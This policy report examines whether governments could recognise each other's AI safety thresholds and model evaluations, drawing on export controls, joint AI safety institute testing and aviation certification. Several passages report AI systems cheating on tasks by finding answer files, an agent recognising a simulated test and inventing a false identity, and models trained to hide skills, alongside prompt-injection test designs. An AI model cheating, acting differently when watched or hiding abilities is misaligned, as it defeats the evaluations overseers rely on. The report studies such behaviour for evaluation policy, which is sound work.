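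1. The United States and a partner control the same item under their own laws.
2. The US Commerce Department decides that the partner's control is equivalent and publishes the country's name beside that item.
3. Companies can then export the item to that country without an individual licence.

The exception covers quantum computers and some chipmaking technology, but not AI chips. It comes close to recognising a partner's rules, although the US government alone judges whether they are equivalent and can remove a country from the list. A government could offer the same bargain on frontier models, for instance by excusing a developer from a duty if its home country imposed an equivalent one. The incentive worked in export control because each partner could benefit as soon as it adopted the rule, without waiting for the others.

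### The rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls from hardware to models. Its rule required a licence to export the weights of a model trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published them. It also exempted models less powerful than the best published ones, so in practice the threshold would have risen as open models improved. Companies based in the United States or 18 close partner countries could send the weights to most destinations without a licence.

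The rule also limited chip sales to most other countries. A company in one of them could still buy about 1,700 H100 chips a year without a licence, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* warned that smugglers could exploit this by setting up several shell companies.

The figure came from Biden's earlier order on reporting training runs, and the allies had not negotiated it. The 18 partners included only ten of the EU's 27 member states, so the rule would have divided the European single market. The list also left out Singapore and Kenya, both members of the Network. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, complaining that it treated dozens of countries as second-class partners.

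The Pax Silica declaration of November 2026 put no common rule in its place.

### Where the comparison fails

Export controls and safety thresholds give companies different reasons to comply. A computer maker that obeys an export rule loses a foreign sale, but it can still use its best machine at home and sell it to allies. A developer that crosses a safety threshold has to do extra work on the model it most wants to release, even for its home market. Governments may therefore find a common safety threshold harder to defend than an export control when their own industries object.

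A lax ally does less damage to a safety threshold than to an export control. If Japan had sold a supercomputer that the United States refused to sell, the buyer would still have had the computer, and the American refusal would have achieved little. If one ally stops requiring evaluations, the EU can still require them for a model sold in Europe, at least until someone publishes or steals the weights.

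AI compute thresholds may also need to move in the opposite direction from export thresholds. Officials raised the export figure because it was pointless to restrict a computer that anyone could buy elsewhere, and manufacturers also wanted it raised. But a compute threshold meant to catch a given ability has to fall as algorithms improve, and developers have strong reasons to resist that. The MTOPS record contains seven increases and no reductions, so it is evidence that allies can relax a common threshold but not that they could tighten one.

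Clusters are less of a problem for a threshold based on training compute, because it counts the work of every chip in the training run, however the developer connects them. But a developer can use distillation to stay below a compute threshold, much as buyers used clusters to get around the MTOPS limit. In both cases the number is still accurate but no longer reflects the ability that officials care about.

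This history supports only limited conclusions. CISSM (2023), a research centre at the University of Maryland, found that the success of past technology controls depended on the security and economic context, the technology itself, how far it had spread, and what the people involved wanted. COCOM's members had a common enemy, and few companies could make the goods they most wanted to control. Today's allies agree much less about what they fear from AI.

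### Signs that a common figure could last

Two revisions on agreed dates would be better evidence than another joint declaration. The allies could publish both of the limits that Goodman and colleagues proposed, adapted to AI: the lowest training compute at which institutes have found a dangerous ability, and the level below which there are too many models for regulators to examine. If every participating government changed its law within six months of each review, the allies would do considerably better than the United States did after the 2009 agreement.

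At least one of those revisions should lower the threshold. Developers would probably object, and some governments would want an exemption for a promising local company. Adopting the lower figure anyway would show that the allies could put evidence of danger ahead of commercial interests.

The hardest test would be a case like Toshiba's. Japanese officials might find records showing that a Canadian developer used twice the compute it declared, and send them to the Canadian government. Canada would then need a law that let it demand the developer's logs and impose a penalty, and ministers willing to use that law against one of the country's leading companies.

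## Whether different institutes reach the same result on the same model

When a model exceeds the compute threshold and is tested, one government can safely accept another's findings only if its own team would have found roughly the same thing. The best evidence on this comes from three joint exercises by members of the Network.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
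| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four, all unnamed |
| Subjects | School mathematics, reading, multilingual questions | Harmful requests, cyberattacks | Fraud, leaks of private information, cyberattacks |
| Languages | 14, in one test | 10 | 9 |
| Members with a recorded role | 3 | 10 | 9, without the US |

### Three institutes and one mathematics test

The 2024 pilot came closest to a real comparison, because three institutes gave the same model the same questions. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results. On GSM8K, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) made up of school mathematics problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the Americans measured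 96.4 per cent correct and the Singaporeans 89.9 per cent. The British team measured 94.8 per cent.

The teams then shared their code and records, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to the limit on how much the model could write. Once they aligned those settings, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 per cent. The earlier settings had made the model's error rate look almost three times as high as it was, at 10.1 per cent instead of 3.8 per cent.

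On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and the model scored 73.3. Singapore's team added four examples and got 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent extra time improving its instructions, and got 82.7. The British and American margins of error were below half a point, so chance cannot explain the 9.4-point gap between their scores.

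The mathematics result is encouraging for mutual recognition, since the teams found and removed the cause of the discrepancy once they could see each other's records. The reading scores are harder to reconcile because no team had made a mistake. The British tested the model with little help and the Americans tested it with more. A government that received only the number 73.3 would not know how much help the model had been given.

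These conditions were also easy, because the questions were public and any institute could run the model. A test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon has secret questions and needs experts to judge long answers, so the institutes' results would probably differ more.

### Ten languages and mostly one testing team

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the second exercise, which compared how well safeguards worked in ten languages. The institutes translated 699 English prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages, though within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. They worked worst against jailbreaks.

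Singapore's institute ran the tests in every language, so the exercise mainly compared languages rather than institutes. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin Chinese and Japanese tests with the same settings in a slightly different computing environment. This was a useful check on the equipment, but it cannot show what results the two teams would have got from tests they designed themselves.

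Another AI model scored the answers, and people at the institutes then checked its decisions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that this AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate reached 15.0 per cent in Telugu and 18.9 per cent in Japanese. The Japanese figure is surprising, since Japanese is much better represented in training data than Telugu. Some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, so their decisions were also an imperfect standard.

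Britain ran the cyber tests on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, and a French set of 13,000 prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) notes that agreeing on prompts and software before starting saved members time later. This is evidence that harmonised tests are practical, but not much evidence about mutual recognition without harmonisation.

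### Agents and their judges

The third exercise dealt with agents, models that plan their own steps and use tools such as email or a web browser. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that nobody could come to harm. The tasks on fraud and leaks were of three kinds:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passes if it refuses.
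- The user asks for something harmless, but a file or website contains a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passes if the hidden instruction fails and it doesn't refuse the harmless task.
- The user's request is vague or carries a risk the user hasn't noticed, such as posting a message that contains a password. The agent passes if it asks a question or finishes the task safely.

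Model A, a large closed model, passed about 33 to 57 per cent of the tasks, depending on the language. Model B, a smaller open one, passed about 14 to 35 per cent. Across both models, the pass rate in English was about 40 per cent. These rates were much lower than the best results of about 99 per cent in the earlier exercise with ordinary conversation, but that exercise used different models and tasks.

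An agent could fail a harmless task through incompetence, so a low pass rate did not always mean that it was dangerous. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. Canada's team found that agents working in Farsi often left harmful tasks half done because they couldn't operate the translated tools, and it expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their abilities improved.

Canada's chapter reports a 57.1 per cent English pass rate for Model A, while France's reports 60 per cent from the same set of test runs. The most likely reason is that the two teams treated unclassifiable cases differently. The difference would decide the outcome if the limit were 58 per cent, but not if it were 80 per cent.

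Two AI judges marked the agents' work, and human reviewers marked it separately. One judge disagreed with the humans in about 23 per cent of cases on average (15 to 36 per cent, depending on the language) and the other in about 28 per cent (23 to 41 per cent), according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. Both judges were usually too lenient. In one task a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as harmless. In Mandarin Chinese, however, they were stricter than the humans, so an institute could not correct for the leniency with one fixed adjustment.

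Human reviewers also disagreed with one another. They had to decide, for instance, whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Institutes in countries with different privacy laws could reasonably give different answers.

In the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models on Cybench and on an easier set of 79 tasks, with ten attempts at each task. They changed one setting at a time. Changing the instructions or removing a single tool had no significant effect, and doubling the amount of text a model could produce led to almost no extra successes. This is more reassuring than the pilot, because it suggests that some differences in how institutes run tests are harmless.

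The number of attempts mattered more. One model solved 45 of the 79 easier tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 39. An institute that gives a model one attempt could therefore report a much lower success rate than an institute that gives it ten and counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. The test computers also had faults in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks that the models failed, and these may have caused some of the failures.

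Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success rate. That model is Model E in the detailed analysis but Model F in the summary of findings at the end of the same report and in the British institute's announcement, so a partner who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

A government deciding whose results to accept would want to know which institutes have run such tests. Adan and colleagues reviewed the published records of the three exercises and tallied each member's participation.

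| Member | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Designed tests | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

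Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore's institute ran and scored them. Canada's institute translated prompts, marked answers and wrote the analyses of Farsi and Cantonese. That work needs expertise, and the human reviewers caught errors that the AI judges missed. But it gives partners no record of how Canada's institute performs when it runs a model itself.

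The table probably understates what some members did. The pilot report names only its three leaders, and Adan and colleagues point out that members may have had roles that were not recorded. The American institute also tests many models outside these exercises, but it took no part in the third exercise, so no one has published a comparison of its methods for testing agents with those of the other nine members.

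The American and British institutes had earlier worked together to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings in November and December 2024. Those tests showed that two governments could examine an unreleased commercial model at the same time. But the institutes ran separate, complementary tests, so their results do not show whether they would have agreed on the same question.

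By the end of their search in October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no published Network exercise later than July 2025. The models named in the first two exercises all date from 2024. If governments have tested newer models together in private, other governments can't use that work to judge whether the testers agree.

### What the July 2026 guidance covers

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has tried to reduce the differences by agreeing on methods. In July 2026 it completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can score, such as multiple-choice questions.

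Under the guidance, evaluators should first define what they are measuring, then keep full records and state how uncertain the result is. They should also note whether the model's safeguards were on and which company's servers ran it, since the same model can have quite different abilities when offered by different providers. If an AI judge scores the answers, people should check a sample of the scores.

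The Network's guidance says that, during elicitation, evaluators should not improve their prompts on the questions they use for the final score, because the prompts might then work only on those questions. It suggests using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test, plus a handful for early experiments. With 200 questions, that might leave 50 for the final score. If a model answered half of them correctly, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so guarding against overfitted prompts makes the score less precise. The Network calls these shares a rule of thumb and recommends working out how many questions a test needs.

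The guidance does not cover several things that matter more to governments:

- **Agents**, although many of its practices also apply to them.
- **Safeguards** and **propensities**.
- **Human uplift**, which researchers measure by comparing people who use a model with people who have only, say, an internet search.
- **Expert assessment** of whether a model can do specialised professional work.
- **Interpretation of results**, including what a score implies about danger.

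Two institutes could therefore follow every rule in the guidance and still draw opposite conclusions from the same score. They could also get different scores, because the guidance says evaluators should always mark answers in the same way but lets them vary the prompts when they want to see the best a model can do. The British and American teams did this with the reading test. The UK AI Security Institute says the next round of work will focus particularly on agents.

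### Two scores on either side of a limit

Suppose two institutes each ask the same model 100 questions about cyberattacks, and their governments have agreed to require stronger safeguards if the model can answer more than 60 per cent of such questions. One institute reports a score of 50 and the other 62.

Each score depends partly on which questions the institute happened to pick. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends that almost all evaluators report a confidence interval, the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions. It gives the example of 83 right answers out of 100, which has a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 89. A common approximation for the margin of error, where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions, is:

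margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a score of 50: 1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 100) ≈ 9.8 points, so the range is 40.2 to 59.8

For a score of 62: 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) ≈ 9.5 points, so the range is 52.5 to 71.5

The ranges overlap. The margin on the 12-point difference between the scores is:

1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 ÷ 100 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100) ≈ 13.7 points

The difference is smaller than its margin of error, so both institutes may have measured the same ability. Their combined score is 112 out of 200, or 56 per cent, with a range of about 49 to 63. If the model could answer 56 per cent of all such questions, two equally careful institutes would get scores at least 12 points apart about one time in ten.

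The governments may still act differently, and the decision depends on their rule as well as on the score.

| Rule for requiring stronger safeguards | Score of 50 | Score of 62 | Combined, 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is above 60 | No | Yes | No |
| Any part of the range is above 60 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The whole range is above 60 | No | No | No |

A cautious government would choose the middle rule, and one more worried about burdening developers would choose the last. Both choices are consistent with the evidence, but each government can apply its rule only if its partner sends the number of questions and the range along with the score.

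More questions would help. To tell a true 56 from the limit of 60, an institute would need about 600:

1.96² × 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 0.04² ≈ 592

That is feasible with multiple-choice questions but hardly with tasks that take an expert a day to mark. The calculation also assumes that each institute picked its own questions at random. If both had used the same 100 questions, luck in the choice of questions could not explain the gap, and a difference in method would be a more likely cause. Adding questions would not close such a gap, just as it would not have brought the pilot's reading scores together.

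### Three results from one set of attempts

The choice of scoring rule can matter more than all of this. METR, an American non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026 METR reported that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not regard the figures as robust.

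A simple example shows how this can happen. Say that a model makes 100 attempts at a group of long tasks. It solves 45 properly, cheats in 30, for example by finding a file with the answers, and fails the other 25. Its success rate is then:

- 45 ÷ 100 = 45 per cent if cheating counts as failure
- 45 ÷ 70 ≈ 64 per cent if the testers leave those attempts out
- 75 ÷ 100 = 75 per cent if cheating counts as success

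The model scores below the halfway mark under one rule and well above it under the other two. None of the rules is always right. Someone who wants to know whether a model can do honest engineering work should count cheating as failure. In a security test, finding a way in that the testers hadn't thought of may be the skill that worries a government. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when a task is too hard.

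METR's highest figure is at least 24 times its lowest, even though both come from the same set of tests. Two institutes that had not agreed on how to treat cheating could differ by as much without either making a mistake. They can solve this easily by agreeing on a rule in advance or by reporting all three figures.

### Why good testers can still disagree

Differences in elicitation are the hardest to remove, because results depend on each team's skill and time. If one team gets a model to write working attack code and another doesn't, the model clearly has the ability, and averaging their scores would understate it. Partners looking for dangerous capabilities should therefore give most weight to the highest score that passes a check for cheating and over-tuned prompts.

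Leaked questions have the opposite effect, because a model trained on them can look more capable than it is. It might answer 80 per cent of the public questions but only 55 per cent of similar ones it has never seen. ISED recommends that evaluators keep a large share of each test private and compare the model's scores on the public and private questions. But if every institute keeps its own secret questions, no two institutes run the same test. They could share a small common set in confidence to check whether their private tests are equally hard.

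A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English tasks in which an agent seemed to know that its surroundings were simulated. In one, the agent invented a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while describing the task as an exercise and warning against real-world misuse. An institute with crude simulated tools could therefore see more harmful behaviour than one with realistic tools. Other models might behave better when they notice a test, which would make results obtained with crude tools too reassuring. The Network's guidance warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so reading the transcripts can't rule this out.

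### Unequal access

Suppose a developer gives one institute a version of a model without safeguards and another institute the public version, and both ask the same 100 questions. The version without safeguards answers 60 correctly. The public version refuses 30 questions and answers 60 per cent of the other 70 correctly, so it scores 42. The 18-point gap comes from the refusals, not from either institute's competence. If the limit were 50, one score would be above it and the other below.

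Adan and colleagues argue that access alone does not make an evaluator independent. Evaluators must also be able to choose their methods, repeat the test and publish what they find without pressure from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers. An institute that loses access after a critical report can't check the next version of the model. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make results useful now that leading companies have promised to give outside evaluators access. Giving partner institutes the same access on the same written terms would help make results useful for mutual recognition.

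Adan and colleagues propose that each participant in a joint exercise should have direct access to the models and lead at least one group of tasks, including its scoring. This would be slower than letting Singapore or Britain run everything, but it would produce evidence on institutes that so far have little or no public record of running models. That evidence could be used in the peer assessments that a recognition agreement needs.

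### A comparison that would settle the question

Laboratories in other fields check their reliability by measuring identical samples without seeing each other's results. AI institutes could do the same, with five of them testing the same three models. One should be a current frontier model, and the developer would have to give all five the same version, without safeguards, for the same number of days. Another should be a model that researchers have trained to hide a known skill, so that the organisers know the right answer. The comparison would have five steps:

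1. Each institute registers its plan, including how it will score cheating, and has no contact with the others until it has submitted its results.
2. All five run one identical test three times, with the same questions, prompts and scoring. Any differences come from chance, equipment or software.
3. Each then uses its own methods to answer one practical question, such as whether the model can break into a company network without help.
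4. Each submits a score, a range and a verdict on whether the model is above an agreed limit.
5. The institutes exchange transcripts and mark each other's, which separates differences in scoring from differences in elicitation.

Suppose that in the second step each institute asks 1,000 questions, and the scores are 52, 55, 58, 61 and 64. Their standard deviation, which measures their spread around the average, is about 4.7 points. Chance in the choice of questions would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.6 points, and less than that here because all five institutes used the same questions. The institutes would have to find the cause of the differences before they recognised each other's results. Until then, they could treat any score within about 9 points of a limit, roughly twice the standard deviation, as undecided and ask a second institute to repeat the test.

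The verdicts in the fourth step matter most. If all five institutes found the hidden skill and agreed about the frontier model, governments would have good reason to accept results from any of them. If two missed the skill, their partners should not yet rely on their reassuring findings, even if the scores on the fixed test had matched closely.

The fifth step could begin now because it doesn't require a developer's cooperation. Institutes already hold transcripts from the 2025 exercise, and a few institutes could mark the same 200 transcripts without seeing each other's decisions.

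## How aviation authorities accept each other's certificates

If AI institutes could show that they reach the same verdicts, governments might consider accepting each other's approvals, the most demanding step. Governments have gone furthest with this in aviation, where an airliner registered in Brazil can land in Paris without a French official checking its design. But when a French airline buys a new American model, European officials still issue their own certificate for the design, and they have examined new Boeing designs more closely since the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

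### The Chicago Convention

Governments signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in 1944, and nearly every country has since joined. FCDO (1953), the British foreign ministry's copy of the treaty, contains four linked rules:

- **Article 31:** An aircraft that flies abroad needs a certificate of airworthiness from its country of registration, which may issue one or validate another country's.
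- **Article 33:** Other members must recognise that certificate if the requirements behind it meet the minimum international standards.
- **Article 37:** The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), now a UN agency, adopts and amends those standards.
- **Article 38:** A country that departs from a standard must notify ICAO, which tells the other members. If ICAO amends a standard, a country that does not follow has 60 days to give notice.

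Members can therefore keep different rules, but they have to declare the differences. If an aircraft fell short of a standard when it was certified, its certificate must list every shortcoming, and the aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission. An AI agreement could copy this by attaching a list of failed or missing tests to a model's approval.

The treaty also deals with people who look for an easier authority abroad. If a citizen gets a pilot's licence from another country, their own government may refuse to recognise it for flights over its territory. The allies might want a similar rule for developers that avoid their home authority and seek approval from a more lenient partner.

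Article 33 mainly helps visiting aircraft. If a French airline buys an American jet and registers it in France, France has to issue the certificate, so European officials need to be satisfied with the design. Separate agreements between authorities cover such cases.

### Audits and ratings

A promise to recognise certificates that meet a standard is worth little if nobody checks whether the issuing country applies the standard. ICAO introduced compulsory audits of its members in 1999. Its auditors look at eight areas, from aviation law to accident investigation. ICAO publishes the scores but can't fine a country that does badly.

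The United States runs its own programme, which does carry a penalty. Since 1992 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has judged whether foreign authorities supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. Airlines from a country in Category 2, the failing grade, may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add any. The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021 and restored its higher rating in September 2023.

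ICAO's audits and the American ratings both check a country's aviation authority rather than approve aircraft. Trager and colleagues' plan for certifying countries would check AI regulators in the same way. ICAO's audits cover nearly every country but carry no direct penalty. The American ratings are backed by an effective penalty, but one government decides them.

### How a design crosses the Atlantic

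The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) follow detailed joint rules set out in EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures*. The current version took effect in November 2023, and the two agencies amended it in June 2025, according to the FAA's *US-EU Safety Agreement*. The authority in the designer's home country certifies the design, and the importing authority validates it by one of three routes.

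| Route | Typical use | What the importing authority does |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Minor design changes, most repair designs, standard equipment | Nothing, since the home authority's approval is enough |
| Streamlined validation | Simple changes that alter the certificate; most new propellers and piston engines | Issues its own certificate within 15 or 20 working days, without a technical review |
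| Technical validation | New aircraft types; major changes that involve new technology or an exemption from a rule | Examines agreed items, then issues its own certificate |

Suppose an American company designs a business jet and wants to sell it in France:

1. The company applies to the FAA, which lists the rules that the jet must meet. If the design has an unusual feature that no rule covers, the FAA writes a special condition for it.
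2. The company also applies for European validation, through the FAA. EASA acknowledges the application within ten working days and has 30 to ask for missing documents.
3. EASA drafts a work plan, which names the subjects it will examine. These may include new technology, exemptions, and points on which European and American rules differ significantly. If EASA adds anything outside the permitted subjects, the FAA will challenge it.
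4. EASA's specialists attend briefings and may fly the jet to get to know it. They are not supposed to use these flights to repeat the FAA's tests.
5. EASA examines the subjects in its plan. For everything else, the FAA checks the jet against the European rules as well as its own.
6. The FAA certifies in writing that the jet meets the European rules, and EASA issues its certificate.

The fifth step is the most useful for AI. The home authority can apply both agencies' rules, so the agencies don't have to agree that the rules are equivalent. EASA must give the FAA's findings on European rules the same weight as its own. If the agencies disagree about interpretation, each decides what its own rules mean.

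This depends on trust. To maintain it, the agencies tell each other about significant changes to their laws, organisation and delegation of work, and each year they audit a sample of the approvals they accepted without review. They can't reopen an old certificate after an audit unless the audit reveals an unsafe condition or a breach of environmental rules, so manufacturers don't have to fear that a disagreement between officials will ground their aircraft.

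EASA also revises the list of subjects it may examine. In December 2025, it removed two items on off-the-shelf electronics from its list for large American aircraft and added one on multicore processors (EASA, 2025). The FAA keeps a similar list for European designs. An AI authority could likewise add a new kind of agent to its list without renegotiating the whole agreement.

Canada has its own agreements with both sides. Its procedures with the EU, set out in EASA's *Technical Implementation Procedures for Airworthiness and Environmental Certification* (2018), had reached their fourth revision by December 2018.

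Before the MAX crashes, the FAA and EASA were moving towards checking less of each other's work. Aviation Today (2017) reported that in October 2017 the FAA published revised procedures with EASA to reduce unnecessary duplication. In a plan from the same period, EASA set out to "maximize reliance" on the home authority's findings.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017, and EASA validated it soon afterwards. The aircraft had a new automatic system called MCAS, which could push the nose down. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. DW reported that investigators suspected MCAS had pushed the nose down before both crashes because a single faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall.

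After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with unwanted movement of the horizontal stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS controlled. The FAA issued the order on 7 November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash, according to its *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019).

American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve parts of a design on its behalf. The FAA had delegated much of the work on the MAX this way, including work on MCAS. It later asked an international panel to review what had gone wrong. Besides the FAA and NASA, the panel included authorities from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, Europe, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (Bellamy, 2019).

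Shepardson and Freed's *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (2019) reports the panel's finding that Boeing's submissions did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the FAA knew too little about the system, and was too little involved, to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. Insurance Journal's *Global Safety Regulators Fault U.S., 'Undue Pressure' from Boeing for 737 Max* (2019) adds that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the employees who held FAA authority. AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the panel nevertheless concluded that the amount of delegated work need not reduce safety if there is enough FAA oversight.

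When an aviation authority delegates certification work, foreign authorities that accept its certificate also rely on whoever did that work, which is not obvious from the certificate. The US–EU procedures commit EASA to recognising the FAA's delegation system. European officials who accepted an FAA finding on the MAX could therefore have been relying on a Boeing employee whose managers wanted the aircraft approved. An AI institute that accepts a partner's result would face the same problem if the developer's staff had run some of the tests.

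Authorities abroad stopped the MAX from flying before the FAA did:

- **11 March 2019:** China grounded the aircraft, followed by Indonesia. The FAA said that it still considered the MAX airworthy.
- **12 March:** Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU stopped flights.
- **13 March:** Canada grounded the MAX, and the United States followed a few hours later.

These authorities had seen less of the design than the FAA, and nobody yet knew the cause of the second crash. They were still right to act. If they had been required to wait for the FAA, airlines would have kept flying a dangerous aircraft for up to two days longer.

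The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. EASA reviewed the flight controls as a whole, including MCAS, and ran its own test flights. It approved the aircraft's return in January 2021 with conditions that went further than the FAA's. For example, it allowed pilots to switch off a stall warning that had gone off by mistake, and temporarily banned autopilot use for some high-precision landings. Canada also ran its own flight tests and lifted its ban a week before EASA did.

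In December 2020 Congress limited what the FAA could delegate and made it illegal to interfere with employees doing delegated work. Foreign authorities became more cautious too. Sassofia (2026), an aviation training company, says EASA now examines critical parts of new Boeing designs, such as flight controls, much more closely. The written procedures have changed less. Each agency is still supposed to use the other's certification system as much as possible, so most of the change is probably in how much EASA chooses to examine within the permitted subjects.

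### Gulfstream and Bombardier

Canada's more cautious approach became part of a trade dispute in January 2026, when President Trump accused Canada of refusing to certify four business jets made by Gulfstream, an American company whose main Canadian rival is Bombardier. He threatened a 50 per cent tariff and wrote that the United States was "hereby decertifying" all Canadian-made aircraft until Canada certified the jets, according to CFJC Today's *Trump threatens tariffs, decertification on Canadian-made aircraft* (2026).

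| Gulfstream model | FAA approval | Canadian approval |
|---|---|---|
| G500 | 2018 | 15 February 2026 |
| G600 | 2019 | 15 February 2026 |
| G700 | 2024 | 23 February 2026 |
| G800 | 2025 | 23 February 2026 |

Trump later claimed Canada had held up the jets for ten years, which can't be right, because the FAA only approved the first of them in 2018. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, said the delay concerned ice in the fuel system, according to The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026). The FAA had granted an exemption that let Gulfstream certify its jets first and deal with the icing problem later, but Transport Canada was reluctant to do the same. Gradek also said Canada used to "rubber-stamp" aircraft the FAA had approved, but became much stricter after the MAX crashes.

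Canada's scrutiny was reasonable on safety grounds. Under the US–EU procedures, a new exemption is one reason an importing authority may look more closely at a design. But Khaleej Times' *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals* reports that EASA certified the G800 in the same month as the FAA, so a less cautious reading of the evidence was also reasonable.

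The American register listed 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft at the time. White House officials soon said that Trump's threat applied only to new aircraft, according to Castanet's *Canada green-lights latest Gulfstream business jets after Trump tariff threat*. It was also unclear how he could carry it out, because decertifying aircraft is the FAA's job. In early February the Canadian government said it was working with the FAA and both manufacturers to resolve the matter while protecting safety, according to Bloomberg's *Canada Seeks to Resolve Gulfstream Dispute After Trump Threat* (2026).

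Canada approved all four jets within a month of the threat, and the mass decertification did not go ahead. The G700 and G800 still had to meet the American icing condition, and AP (2026) reported that Gulfstream had until the end of 2026 to do so. Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied that political pressure had affected the decisions. That may be true, but the timing makes it hard for outsiders to believe. Richard Leblanc, a professor of governance at York University, called on Transport Canada to explain what had changed. Transport Canada could have answered best by publishing the evidence behind the approvals.

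The quarrel continued after the approvals. Trade talks between the two countries collapsed in August, and on 7 September Trump posted that Bombardier should no longer sell in the United States. A recognition agreement can require officials to give safety reasons for withdrawing a certificate, but it can't stop a president from using market access as a threat. American officials could put the same pressure on an ally that was slow to approve an American AI model.

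### How far AI models resemble aircraft

An aircraft's design is stable because it is a fixed set of drawings and specifications that the manufacturer needs approval to change. A model's weights are in one way even more stable, because every copy is identical, whereas an authority has to check that each aircraft is built as designed. But developers often change a model's tools and safeguards, and they have much less evidence about which changes are minor than aviation engineers have gathered over decades.

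**Measured failure rates.** Regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The MAX did far worse. Airlines had 387 of them when the authorities grounded it, about 660 days after the first delivery. Even if all 387 had flown ten hours a day throughout that time, which greatly overstates their use, the rate would be:

387 × 660 × 10 ≈ 2.6 million flight hours

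2 crashes ÷ 2.6 million ≈ 7.8 × 10^-7 per hour

That is nearly 800 times the permitted rate. Boeing had not applied the strictest limit to MCAS because it classed a failure of the system as less than catastrophic, assuming that pilots would respond correctly within seconds. Even aviation's numerical limits depend on judgements that can be wrong, but they gave officials a standard to compare the crashes with. AI has no accepted equivalent, and flight hours would be a poor guide to one because AI failures don't only happen by chance. An attacker can search for a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards and then use it a thousand times.

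After a crash, the country where it happened normally leads an investigation under ICAO's standards. The country where the aircraft was designed takes part, and the final report is usually public. Every authority that accepted the design can then learn whether the original approval was wrong. California and EU laws require developers to report serious AI incidents to officials, but neither requires an independent public investigation of this kind.

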